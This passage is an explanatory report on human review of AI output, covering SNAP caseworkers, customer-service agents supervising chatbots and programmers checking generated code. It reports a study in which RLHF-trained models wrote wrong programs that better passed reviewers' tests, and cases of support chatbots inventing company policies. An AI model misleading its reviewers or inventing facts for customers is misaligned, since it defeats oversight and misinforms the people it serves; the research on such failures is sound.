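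The results on the easy questions are the most worrying, because caseworkers knew enough to catch those errors. Three in four answered correctly without help, but fewer than one in three did when the screen suggested a wrong answer. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two thirds. Calculated from the percentages, the fall is 60% for all caseworkers and 70% for those who passed an attention test.

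Those figures come from only four questions, and they may exaggerate the harm. The researchers sorted questions into easy and hard by how well the control group did, so a question could count as easy partly because the control group was lucky with it. The researchers also picked three questions in advance and gave them to everyone, which avoids this problem. On those three, caseworkers' accuracy still fell by more than half, from 58% alone to 25% with a wrong suggestion, and it rose to 82% with a right one.

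The catch rate was probably somewhat higher than the 19% in the table, because a caseworker could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

Caseworkers did worst on four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances. For example, only clients who are over 60 or disabled can deduct medical expenses from income. Caseworkers answered 33% of these questions correctly without help and only 7% when given a wrong suggestion. The client's age and disability status were on the screen, but caseworkers had to remember that they mattered. Wrong suggestions on these questions are rule errors, the kind that most of the online workers in the emissions experiment also missed.

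### Why right suggestions went unused

Caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions. When the average accuracy of the suggestions rose from 87% to 98%, caseworkers' own accuracy rose by only three percentage points. The researchers call this levelling off above about 80% the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on hard questions, where caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still answered just 65% correctly.

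A reviewer who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones will accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones, as these caseworkers did. Suppose a caseworker would answer 100 of 200 questions correctly alone, and the chatbot answers 180 correctly. When the two disagree, the caseworker can't tell which answer is right and takes the chatbot's half the time.

| | Caseworker would have been right | Caseworker would have been wrong |
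|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right (180) | 90 stay right | 45 become right, 45 stay wrong |
| Chatbot wrong (20) | 5 stay right, 5 become wrong | 10 stay wrong |

The caseworker now gets 140 right, or 70%. There are 45 cases of underreliance and 5 in which overreliance turned a right answer into a wrong one. If a manager persuades the caseworker to take the chatbot's answer four times in five, the cases of underreliance fall to 18, but those of overreliance rise to 8. A warning about AI mistakes would have the opposite effect. To reduce both numbers, the caseworker needs a way to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, such as a source to read.

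The same arithmetic can be written as

accuracy with the chatbot = own accuracy + switching rate × (chatbot's accuracy − own accuracy),

where the switching rate is how often the caseworker gives way in a disagreement. Gosciak and colleagues don't estimate this rate, but 55% fits their results well. With an own accuracy of 49%, it predicts 57%, 70% and 76% for the three groups, and the actual figures were 57%, 73% and 76%. It also predicts the 65% on hard questions. The formula treats all caseworkers alike, which they surely weren't, but it shows that the results don't require one group of gullible people and another of stubborn ones.

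The plateau is also in doubt. At a constant switching rate, caseworkers' accuracy would rise by about half a point for each point of chatbot accuracy, without levelling off, and would stop well short of 100%. A straight line like this fits the researchers' data about as well as their division into three groups does. Accuracy clearly falls short of 100%, but the evidence that it levels off is weak, because only 17 people saw medium-quality suggestions. Among caseworkers who passed the attention test, the medium and good groups scored almost the same (76% and 77%), which looks more like a plateau but covers even fewer people. The difference matters to an employer deciding whether to pay for a better chatbot, because the extra accuracy would be wasted on a true plateau, but about half of it would reach clients if the straight line is right.

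In this experiment, an office that passed on the chatbot's answers unread would have given more correct answers than one whose caseworkers reviewed them. Review did poorly because the caseworkers could rely only on their own knowledge, which was right about half the time.

### Telling a good chatbot from a bad one

At the end, caseworkers estimated what share of the suggestions had been right. Their estimates were almost unrelated to the actual share (a correlation of 0.04). On average they guessed 76%, while the true figure across the group was about 86%. Caseworkers whose chatbot had been wrong on nearly half the questions gave about the same estimates as those whose chatbot had been perfect.

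Caseworkers followed poor chatbots about as often as good ones, and the rate stayed similar throughout the 45 questions. How often a caseworker had accepted earlier suggestions best predicted whether they would accept the next one. Each caseworker seems to have had a general willingness to follow the chatbot, and its mistakes did little to change that.

Caseworkers who had a higher opinion of the chatbot gave more correct answers. The result was the opposite in the emissions experiment, where most of the scored values were wrong. Here only about one suggestion in seven was wrong, and even the worst chatbot was as accurate as an unaided caseworker, so trusting the chatbot helped. This doesn't mean the caseworkers who trusted it were better at checking.

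The suggestions saved almost no time. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without one. Colorado's adjudicators also saved only seconds with their drafting tool. Just over half of the caseworkers with suggestions said the task had taken high or very high mental effort, compared with 61% of those without, but that difference could be chance. The suggestions may have helped people who were getting tired. Over the 45 questions, the control group's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, while accuracy with suggestions rose slightly.

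### How far the results apply

The biggest limitation is that the caseworkers could not look anything up, so they had only their own judgement for checking an answer. In their jobs, 63% of them use Google at least once a day to answer questions, and many also ask colleagues or open policy manuals. The experiment was more like answering from memory while a client waits than answering with time to check the manual. It is unclear how much looking things up would have helped, because people do it only when they doubt an answer, and many of these caseworkers may have had no doubts.

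Specialists had picked the most plausible wrong suggestions, which probably made errors harder to catch than usual, and the most helpful right ones, which probably made the chatbot more useful than usual. The caseworkers also did not have to work out what to ask it.

Multiple-choice questions also make the chatbot look more accurate. On the experiment's questions, a real chatbot built for caseworkers scored 85% with the options listed and 76% on open-ended versions. The format may also make checking easier, because the right answer is on the screen even when the chatbot suggests a wrong one, whereas in a real conversation the caseworker would have to think of it.

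Halfway through, 37% of the caseworkers failed the attention test, which required them to select an answer they would not otherwise have chosen. The test was hard, and those who passed showed the same pattern as everyone else, with an even larger fall on the easy questions. Inattention therefore doesn't explain the results. But the questions were harder than the caseworkers' ordinary work. On average, they said about half resembled situations they dealt with day to day.

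### Fourteen weeks with a real chatbot

The real chatbot in that comparison belongs to Nava, a company that builds software for public services and employs one of the experiment's researchers, Michael Chen. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes how the chatbot searches official documents that Nava has selected, writes a plain-language summary and shows passages from the documents underneath, with links. The model only identifies which paragraphs it used. Ordinary software then copies them from the source, so the model can't invent a quotation, but the summary can still misdescribe a genuine passage. The chatbot is instructed to say when the documents don't answer the question.

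*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. About 65% used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined over time. When asked whether they would recommend it, 40% were enthusiastic, but the overall score of 11 implies that about 29% were unenthusiastic enough to count against it. The evidence on whether it made the work less burdensome was inconclusive, partly because few people answered the final survey.

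The case study also says that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40%. That figure appears to come from the experiment, where suggestions of all quality levels, taken together, raised accuracy by 21 percentage points from 49%. Specialists had selected those suggestions, which had no quotations or links. The 40% is therefore an estimate of what good suggestions might do, and nobody measured it in the caseworkers' daily work.

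*Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (Nava PBC, 2025) lists caseworkers' reasons for using the chatbot, which suggest that they checked both their own knowledge and the chatbot's answers. Some used it to confirm, for instance, which documents a client needed before giving advice, and they liked seeing the sources. Others stopped using it because they already knew the answer, forgot the tool existed or feared that its rules were out of date. Some wanted every answer to show when it was last updated.

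Caseworkers also told Nava that they trusted the chatbot partly because it confirmed what they already knew. Such agreement is a reasonable test if their knowledge is good, but on difficult questions it may only show that the chatbot and the caseworker share a mistake. Asking one question a week also gives people little chance to learn where a tool fails. If the chatbot was wrong as often as it was on the open-ended questions, a typical user would have gotten three or four wrong answers in the whole pilot. The case study doesn't report whether anyone noticed them.

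### How current models do on benefits questions

More caseworkers will soon have such answers to check. In May 2026, the public-services nonprofit Code for America (2026) announced that it was building tools with Anthropic's Claude for government caseworkers, starting with SNAP.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well general-purpose models answer SNAP questions from across the United States. It has 459 scenarios, each with about seven criteria that a good answer should meet, and the score is the share of criteria met. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 77%. Claude Fable 5, which led when the test appeared in June, scores 70% on the current version.

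In the June study of 12 models, a single reply without tools met 28% of the criteria on average. Web search raised that to 33%, letting the model ask follow-up questions raised it to 53%, and doing both raised it to 58%. Part of the gain from follow-up questions may come from longer conversations, which give the model more chances to mention what the graders want. But the right answer often depends on facts the client hasn't given, so a caseworker has good reason to doubt a confident reply from a chatbot that hasn't asked any questions.

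An answer can lose points for leaving out a useful warning, so a score of 77% doesn't mean that 77% of the answers are right, and it can't be compared directly with the accuracy levels in the caseworker experiment. The grader was also a language model, and in a trial its grades matched those of human experts on 81% of the criteria. The model was stricter in 15 of the 22 disagreements, so the scores may be slightly too low.

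Models do much better when someone gives them all the facts and asks for an amount. In PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), models calculate taxes and benefits from descriptions of 100 households. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 95% of the amounts exactly right, but it scored 57% on Vals AI's test. An employer can't assume that a tool that calculates benefits correctly also gives good advice about them.

SNAP specialists found that models struggled most with local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combine several rules. Experienced caseworkers can help check answers about local procedures because they know things that no public website provides. Their memory of the law, however, may be as out of date as the model's answers. Judging by caseworkers' results on questions that depended on the client's circumstances, people also find it hard to combine rules.

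Vals AI published one conversation in full, about how long unused benefits stay on a payment card in Missouri after a person stops qualifying. States can count nine months from each deposit or from the last time the person used the card, and Missouri counts from the deposit. The model output a description of both methods, a note that it could not confirm which one Missouri used, and advice to spend the money within nine months of each deposit. This answer met three of the five criteria. A client who followed the advice would have lost no benefits, and a caseworker would have known to ask the state office which method Missouri uses.

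## Customer service agents using suggested replies and supervising chatbots

The caseworkers spent about half a minute on each question and had one hypothetical client at a time. Online chat agents often have several customers waiting at once. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, human agents typically had two or three chats open and took six to eight seconds to decide whether to use a suggested reply.

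Three large field studies show how agents work under this pressure. They record how often agents used suggestions, how customers rated the chats, and how many problems were resolved or came back. Unlike the caseworker experiment, none used planted errors, so none measured how often agents caught errors. Any conclusion about checking has to be inferred from what the studies did record.

### How often agents followed suggestions

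Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who gave technical support to small American businesses. Their employer, a large software company, gave 1,636 of them an AI assistant in stages, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a very old OpenAI model. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore, and provided links to technical documents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour.

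Some suggestions were pleasantries such as "I can definitely assist you with this!", which contain nothing to check. Others depended on facts from earlier in the chat. If a customer can't track employees' hours on business trips, the right reply depends on which version of the software they have. A customer with the premium version should already have that feature, so something is broken, but a customer with the standard version has to upgrade. An agent with three chats open could easily forget which version the customer mentioned and send a reply that seems sensible but applies to the other version.

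The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied the text or typed something very similar. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and half of the monthly rates for individual agents fell between 23% and 50%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the agents who were most reluctant to follow suggestions at first increased their use of them the most. The least adherent third followed fewer than 20% of suggestions in the first month, but their rate had risen by more than half by the fifth. The most adherent third stayed just above 50%. Agents with more than a year's experience started at 30% and those with less than three months at 37%, but the two groups converged within five months. The pattern also held when the researchers tracked the same individuals over time, so it wasn't only due to reluctant agents leaving.

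### Learning or weaker scrutiny

Adherence, the share of suggestions that agents follow, can rise because agents get better at recognizing good suggestions or because they read all suggestions less carefully.

| | Right suggestions used (of 80) | Wrong suggestions used (of 20) | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 30 | 5 | 35% |
| Fifth month, if the agent has learned which to use | 45 | 5 | 50% |
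| Fifth month, if the agent reads less carefully | 38 | 12 | 50% |

The last two rows have the same adherence, but customers receive more than twice as many wrong replies in the last row. Adherence also rises if agents type the assistant's standard answers from memory, since very similar text counts as adopted.

Software outages provide some evidence that agents learn from the assistant. When it stopped working, agents who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. Even after months of access, only agents who had followed many suggestions at the start were faster during outages.

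These agents could therefore still work without the assistant. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and an agent who had memorized a wrong answer would also be faster. More importantly, agents had no suggestions to check during an outage, so the results don't show how carefully they read suggestions when the assistant was running.

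The share of problems resolved is better evidence of how carefully agents checked the suggestions. It was 82% before agents had the assistant and rose by 1.3 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. If agents had begun passing on many more wrong replies, this share would probably have fallen, although better handling of other chats could have offset some of the fall.

The results for the most skilled agents are the main reason to suspect weaker scrutiny. These agents increased their adherence to the assistant's suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although it did not make them more productive and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some agents may be relying on the assistant too much. A top agent may see little point in writing an excellent reply when an adequate one is already on the screen. That would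 lower quality even if every suggestion were correct, so the decline doesn't prove that these agents were missing errors.

Newer agents became both faster and better at resolving problems, which learning seems to explain better than reduced effort does. For the best agents, reduced effort fits the evidence better.

### Higher ratings and the same number of repeat contacts

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial on Taobao in early 2024. It involved 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience, about half of whom received an AI assistant for four weeks. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or write their own reply.

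Agents sent suggestions unedited in 17% of chats and with edits in 4%. Unedited use rose steadily over the four weeks, while edited use hardly changed. As in the earlier study, the increase could mean either that agents were learning or that they were checking suggestions less carefully.

Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 8% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back about the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of all chats. The estimates imply that using suggestions in every chat would have changed that rate by no more than about two percentage points in either direction.

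Ratings and repeat contacts can diverge because customers rate a chat when it ends, often before they know whether the solution worked. An agent who quickly and politely promises a refund by the next day may get five stars even if nobody has filed the request. Only about 15% of chats received a rating.

Repeat contacts are a better test of whether the agent solved the problem, but they aren't a measure of errors either. A customer may contact the company again because a parcel is still late, or give up after receiving a wrong answer. The assistant also didn't change which refunds and exchanges agents could approve. Ni and colleagues think this is why it improved conversations without resolving more problems. The rate of repeat contacts could therefore have stayed the same whether there were many undetected errors or very few.

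The assistant may also have left agents with less evidence for checking a diagnosis. When agents used it, customers sent fewer pictures, wrote shorter messages and more often gave brief replies such as "yes" and "okay". A customer can easily confirm a suggested diagnosis, but a photograph of the damaged item would give the agent something to check the diagnosis against.

Among the fifth of agents rated highest before the trial, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Among the fifth rated lowest, it raised ratings by 0.81 points but did not change repeat contacts.

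Chance may account for part of this pattern, as with the law students' strongest memos, because agents with unusually low ratings before the trial would tend to improve even without the assistant. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth is almost identical to the raw rise among its members who had the assistant (0.80 points), so the estimate subtracts almost nothing for such improvement. The controls listed with the results cover individual agents and days, but not the changes that would have occurred in each fifth without the assistant. The decline among top agents is more believable because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small one, but its size is uncertain.

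The decline also does not show that top agents accepted more wrong suggestions. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' work. When the agents used it, they seem to have spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation, after the suggestions had stopped. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes.

### The closest thing to a measure of checking

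Taobao's agents record the type of problem, such as a refund or a repair, when a chat ends. Ni and colleagues compared that type with keywords in the assistant's suggestion. Agents were somewhat selective, using suggestions in 22.8% of chats where the two matched and 19.1% where they didn't. The best-rated agents were at most slightly more selective than the rest.

These percentages don't measure how often agents caught wrong suggestions. A suggestion that matches the category can still propose the wrong solution, and a mismatched one may be harmless, because some general offers of help count as mismatches. Agents who corrected a suggestion before sending it count as having used it, and agents who ignored a wrong suggestion may never have read it.

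Five months after the trial, 834 agents answered an anonymous survey about the assistant. Two thirds said they tended to follow it at peak times or when their workload was heavy, when they would have the least time to check. But in the trial's records, agents used suggestions a little less often when they had more chats open. Both could be true, because peak hours and open chats aren't the same thing.

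### Watching a chatbot while serving other customers

Later in 2024, Alibaba tested a chatbot that answered some Taobao customers directly, under human supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise the chatbot while they continued to handle other customers. Fewer than 6% of the chats were routine enough for the chatbot, and the analysis of interventions covers 11,069 of the chats it handled.

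Two algorithms monitored these chats, one for signs of frustration in the customer's messages and the other for requests beyond the chatbot's abilities. Either algorithm could hand the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over at any time.

The table compares the chatbot's chats with similar ones that workers in the control group handled from start to finish. It counts repeat contacts made within seven days.

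| Who or what triggered the takeover | Chats | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, for a technical failure | 4,879 (44%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm, for a frustrated customer | 954 (9%) | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker | 1,362 (12%) | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35%) | No clear change | −0.86 |

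Workers started only 19% of the takeovers. They might have caught more of the failures without the algorithm, because they may have noticed some of the other problems just after it did. But they had other customers to serve, and may have had little financial reason to watch closely. Alibaba paid them for each chatbot conversation whether or not they intervened, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for the chats they handled themselves.

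After a technical failure, workers could still give the customer what the chatbot could not. The algorithm usually handed these chats over early, before the customer was very annoyed. The chats took longer than usual, but ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as when a person handled the whole chat.

Takeovers prompted by customer frustration tended to come late, after several unsuccessful exchanges. By then the worker had to improve the customer's mood as well as solve the problem. Workers also seem to have tried less hard in these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure, and did less to seek information or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of saving these chats. Ratings fell less when workers stepped in on their own initiative, which they generally did earlier.

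This comparison probably exaggerates how badly late rescue works. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it didn't assign frustrated customers at random. The researchers matched chats on details such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message, but these details can't identify which customers in the control group would later become angry. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a human worker too. But workers may have chosen to step into chats that were easier to save.

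The monitoring was also limited because neither algorithm checked whether the chatbot's answers were true. In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of 598. The chatbot replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. After the customer objected again, a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee and arranged to return the rest. The customer caught the discrepancy, which comparing the two amounts was enough to reveal.

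### When the customer notices first

The customer may also be the first person to notice when a support bot invents a policy. In April 2025, Cursor, an AI programming tool, was logging users out when they switched devices. Users who contacted support got an email signed "Sam" that called this "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the policy did not exist and that Sam was a bot. After users discussed the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, one of Cursor's founders apologized and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

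Air Canada's chatbot had earlier told customers about a refund policy that didn't exist. Customers can't easily catch such errors because they can't see a company's internal rules. Cursor's users had an advantage because they could compare their experiences in public.

The usual measures of service could easily have missed the Cursor error. A customer who believed the email would have had no reason to sound frustrated or write again, so the company's records could have shown the problem as resolved while the bug continued.

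## Programmers and non-programmers checking generated code

A programmer can run generated code and see what it does before using it, which is a big advantage over a support agent, who can't try out a reply before sending it to a customer. But a run shows only what the code does with the inputs someone tried.

### An order of exactly $100

Suppose a company takes 10% off orders of $100 or more. An employee asks a model for a function, meaning a small reusable piece of code, that works out the invoice total, and gets this:

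```
def invoice_total(order):
    if order > 100:
        return order * 0.90
    return order
```

The symbol ">" means "greater than", so an order of exactly $100 gets no discount. The function should use ">=", which means "greater than or equal to".

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Run an order of $250 | $225, as the policy requires | No |
| Run an order of $40 | $40, as the policy requires | No |
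| Run an order of exactly $100 | $100, when the policy requires $90 | Yes, if the tester works out the right total from the policy |
| Read the code | "order > 100" | Yes, if the reader knows the symbol and compares the line with the policy |

An employee who asks the model to write tests for a function it wrote may get one that repeats the function's mistake, such as expecting a total of $100 for a $100 order when the policy gives a different total. That test passes and looks like extra assurance. The expected total has to come from the policy.

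Testing more random orders is an inefficient way to find an error at the $100 limit. If one order in 200 comes to exactly $100, a random batch of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including one. A better test uses the limit and a value on either side of it, such as $99.99, $100 and $100.01. Anyone who knows the policy can do this without reading any code.

Reading code works better than testing it when the code does something nobody asked for. Suppose the function also withheld the discount on orders above $5,000. A tester who doesn't know about that limit has no reason to try an order that large, but someone reading the code can see the extra line.

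### Wrong programs that pass a reviewer's tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often programmers accept wrong programs, and whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes those programs harder to catch. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong outputs that look right, the training can reward those outputs as well as correct ones.

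The reviewers were ten computer science and electronic engineering students with experience programming in Python. They judged solutions that a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, had written to difficult programming problems, some before the training and some after it. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct judgement.

The students accepted 30% of the wrong programs the model wrote before the training and 48% of those it wrote afterward. Their overall approval rate rose by 14 percentage points, although the model's programs were hardly more often correct. Reduced effort does not explain the change, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

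Those tests were the problem because some wrong programs from after the training passed all three to five that a student wrote, while wrong programs from before it typically failed the first. In one example, the earlier program passed 58% of the full set of tests for its programming task and the later one passed 27%, yet only the earlier one failed the reviewer's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small named parts, so students relied more on running them.

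For programs, though, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train the model on. In a pilot, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the students' judgements almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63). But it also trained the model on the kind of test that the students would later write.

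The result is therefore best read as a warning about rewarding code for passing weak tests. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the model improved and its wrong programs misled people far less often. A parallel experiment with questions about long texts gives more support to the wider concern, because its rewards did come from models of human judgements. Reviewers with three minutes per answer accepted 41% of wrong answers before one version of the training and 65% after it.

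There were only ten reviewers, and the increase in their errors on programs was barely statistically significant. The model is also small and long out of date, so 48% is not an estimate of what reviewers miss today. The practical lesson is that reviewers often think first of tests the code already passes. A reviewer with ten minutes would do better to test inputs at the limits, empty inputs and other unusual cases.

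### Security flaws in code that works

Even a thorough set of ordinary tests can miss a security flaw, because the flaw appears only when someone enters something no ordinary user would. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on this, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Everyone could search the web, and 33 people could also use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The other 14 had no assistant.

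| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The folder task shows how such a flaw can go unnoticed in testing. The assistant's code often checked only that a file's address began with "/safedir", the permitted folder. The address "/safedir/../payroll" also begins with "/safedir", but ".." means "go up one folder", so the address leads outside the permitted folder. A tester who tries one file inside the folder and an ordinary address outside it will see the code behave correctly both times.

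In the database task, the risk came from pasting a person's name straight into a database command. A name such as "Maria" works, but an attacker can type part of a command instead and make the database run it. Among participants with the assistant, 36% wrote code with this flaw, compared with 7% of the others.

Some participants tested the code. One added a missing line to the assistant's code for signing messages, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed, but the code was insecure even though it was correct. Another participant's tests missed several faults in the C task, including a space in memory too small for the text it had to hold.

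On every task, participants with the assistant nevertheless rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. On the folder task, assistant users with insecure solutions also trusted the assistant to write secure code much more than those with secure ones (4.0 compared with 1.5 on the survey's scale). The professionals in Basili and Selby's study had similarly overrated their own testing four decades earlier.

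Perry and colleagues' regression does not fully support their claim that the assistant group's code was significantly less secure. After they adjusted for participants' backgrounds, a difference as large as the one across all five tasks would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the comparison group had only 14 people. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, in which an assistant led to only 10% more security bugs. That experiment used C, and Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in C.

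Codex is very old, and newer models may avoid many of these flaws. But however rarely the folder flaw occurs, a reviewer can't find it without knowing what ".." does.

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* also describes a software version of the fabricated source. Programs often use packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish online, and assistants sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. Unlike an invented court case, the package will then turn up when a reviewer looks for it, so the reviewer also has to find out who published it and when.

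### Code that answers a different question

Code can also be secure and run without errors but answer a different question from the one the user meant. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a seller who asks how many items bought in November were returned. The seller wants the number of different products, which is two, but the model's code adds up the units and gives five. Both readings of "items" are reasonable, and five is a believable answer.

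The researchers watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses like this one. All had analysed data before, but more than half had at most basic programming skills. They had to decide whether OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs code to analyse data, had answered an intern's question correctly. They could see the tool's explanation and code, the original data, and a table for each main step.

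Most analysts began by following what the code did, and often turned to the data once something seemed wrong. Some of the best clues required no programming. One analyst saw *Jurassic World* in a list that should have contained only Bollywood films. Another thought 2,800 flights into one city in a day was too many. In a third case, an analyst looked through the original table and found that a search for Nivea products had left out the brand "Nivea Men".

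The model's explanation was a less reliable guide. One analyst used it and the code to work out what the answer about returned items should look like, then accepted the result because it matched. The explanation and the result contained the same misunderstanding, so they were bound to agree. It is safer to write down a rough expectation from the question and the data before reading how the model got its answer.

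Gu and colleagues don't report how often analysts caught errors, but their record of each check allows a rough estimate. Analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses (72%) and in 6 of the 13 checks of sound ones. The true catch rate could well be lower than 72%, because analysts who noticed a possible problem didn't necessarily conclude that the analysis was wrong, and some may have suspected the wrong thing. The analysts were also unusually alert, since the researchers had warned them about possible errors and put one in the practice task.

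Analysts often found errors faster when the model's output listed its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, one listed assumption was that a column headed "2021" gave each hotel's rank in that year. The assumption was false, and an analyst who knew the data could reject it without opening the code.

Programmers seem to recognize that testing suits some tasks better than others. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 211 students after seven assignments. The students reported testing more often in structured tasks and searching the web more often in open-ended ones. Their answers don't show how many errors either method caught.

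### Seeing values as the program runs

A program's final answer often doesn't show which step went wrong. Programmers can add lines that print the values at each step, but this takes time, and they have to repeat it for every version they consider. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that automatically shows these values beside the code and updates them after every change.

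Seventeen people took part, 15 of them students. Eight could see the live values, and nine had to press a button to run the code. In each of two ten-minute tasks, they chose among five suggestions from a model and could edit the one they picked.

One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a piece of text and, if two pairs tied, to return the one that came first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions did this correctly. Some, like the invoice function, failed only in one case, here a tie. The text the researchers supplied contained a tie, but the final answer was a single pair of letters, which didn't show that there had been one.

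Three people without live values submitted code that ignored the rule about ties. One hadn't run the code, and the other two had tried only one suggestion on the supplied text. One of them had relied partly on an incorrect comment in the code saying that it settled ties alphabetically. Five of the eight people with live values saw the tie in the intermediate counts, and the other three found the problem in other ways.

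In the second task, which involved a table of data about dogs, three people without live values ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. All six failures in the experiment therefore happened without live values, but Ferdowsi and colleagues found that the difference within each task could easily be due to chance.

Counting people instead of tasks gives a stronger result. Five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. A comparison chosen after seeing the results tends to look stronger than it is, so this evidence is promising but not conclusive.

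Live values also reveal an error only when the input triggers it. If the supplied text had contained no tie, the display would have shown nothing wrong. An employee who watches the invoice function run on a $250 order will see correct values at every step.

### Confirming tests that the model proposes

Someone therefore has to think of the case where an order is exactly $100. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool that can sometimes find such cases by itself. It has a model write several drafts of the code and several possible tests, then runs every test on every draft. It first asks the user about the test that divides the drafts most evenly, because either answer will eliminate many of them.

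Suppose the model writes five drafts of the invoice function, three with ">" and two with ">=". An order of $250 gives the same total in all five, so asking about it would not help choose between them. An order of $100 gives $100 in three drafts and $90 in two. The tool would ask whether an order of $100 should come to $90, and if the user says yes, it would discard the three wrong drafts. This fails if the model doesn't propose that test, or if all five drafts contain the same mistake, because then no test will separate them.

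Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether this helps people by giving three short tasks to 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. In each task, participants had to identify the one correct draft out of five. They did one task without help, and in each of the other two they answered questions about two proposed tests.

| Help | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds |
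| Say whether each proposed test is right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supply the right output for each test | 64% | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few participants. The result for supplying outputs and the differences in time are less certain. Participants also found checking less demanding with either kind of help.

The tests helped partly because correct answers about them removed one or two wrong drafts before the participant saw the drafts. That would raise the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to between one in four and one in three, which is too little to explain the whole improvement. The tests probably also made the task clearer. People without tests who had questions about the instructions struggled to explain what confused them until they had thought of an example.

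Confirming a proposed answer can be easier than finding one, but people may also confirm a wrong answer. In one test, people had to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, starting from 0. The right answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. If the tool had proposed 3, some people might have agreed with that too.

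People did reject the proposed tests in another task, where both were wrong. One test accepted "Hello_world" although the instructions allowed only lowercase letters, which is an easy mistake to see. Missing a subtler mistake could do more damage here than in ordinary checking, because a wrong answer from the user makes the tool delete the correct draft. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want users to be able to skip questions they aren't sure about.

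### Review in professional teams

The programs in these experiments were short enough to check in a few minutes. Professional programmers usually submit changes to a much larger body of code, and a colleague reviews each change before it is added. Panko found that code inspectors do best at about 100 lines an hour. At that pace, an 800-line change would take a full working day to review.

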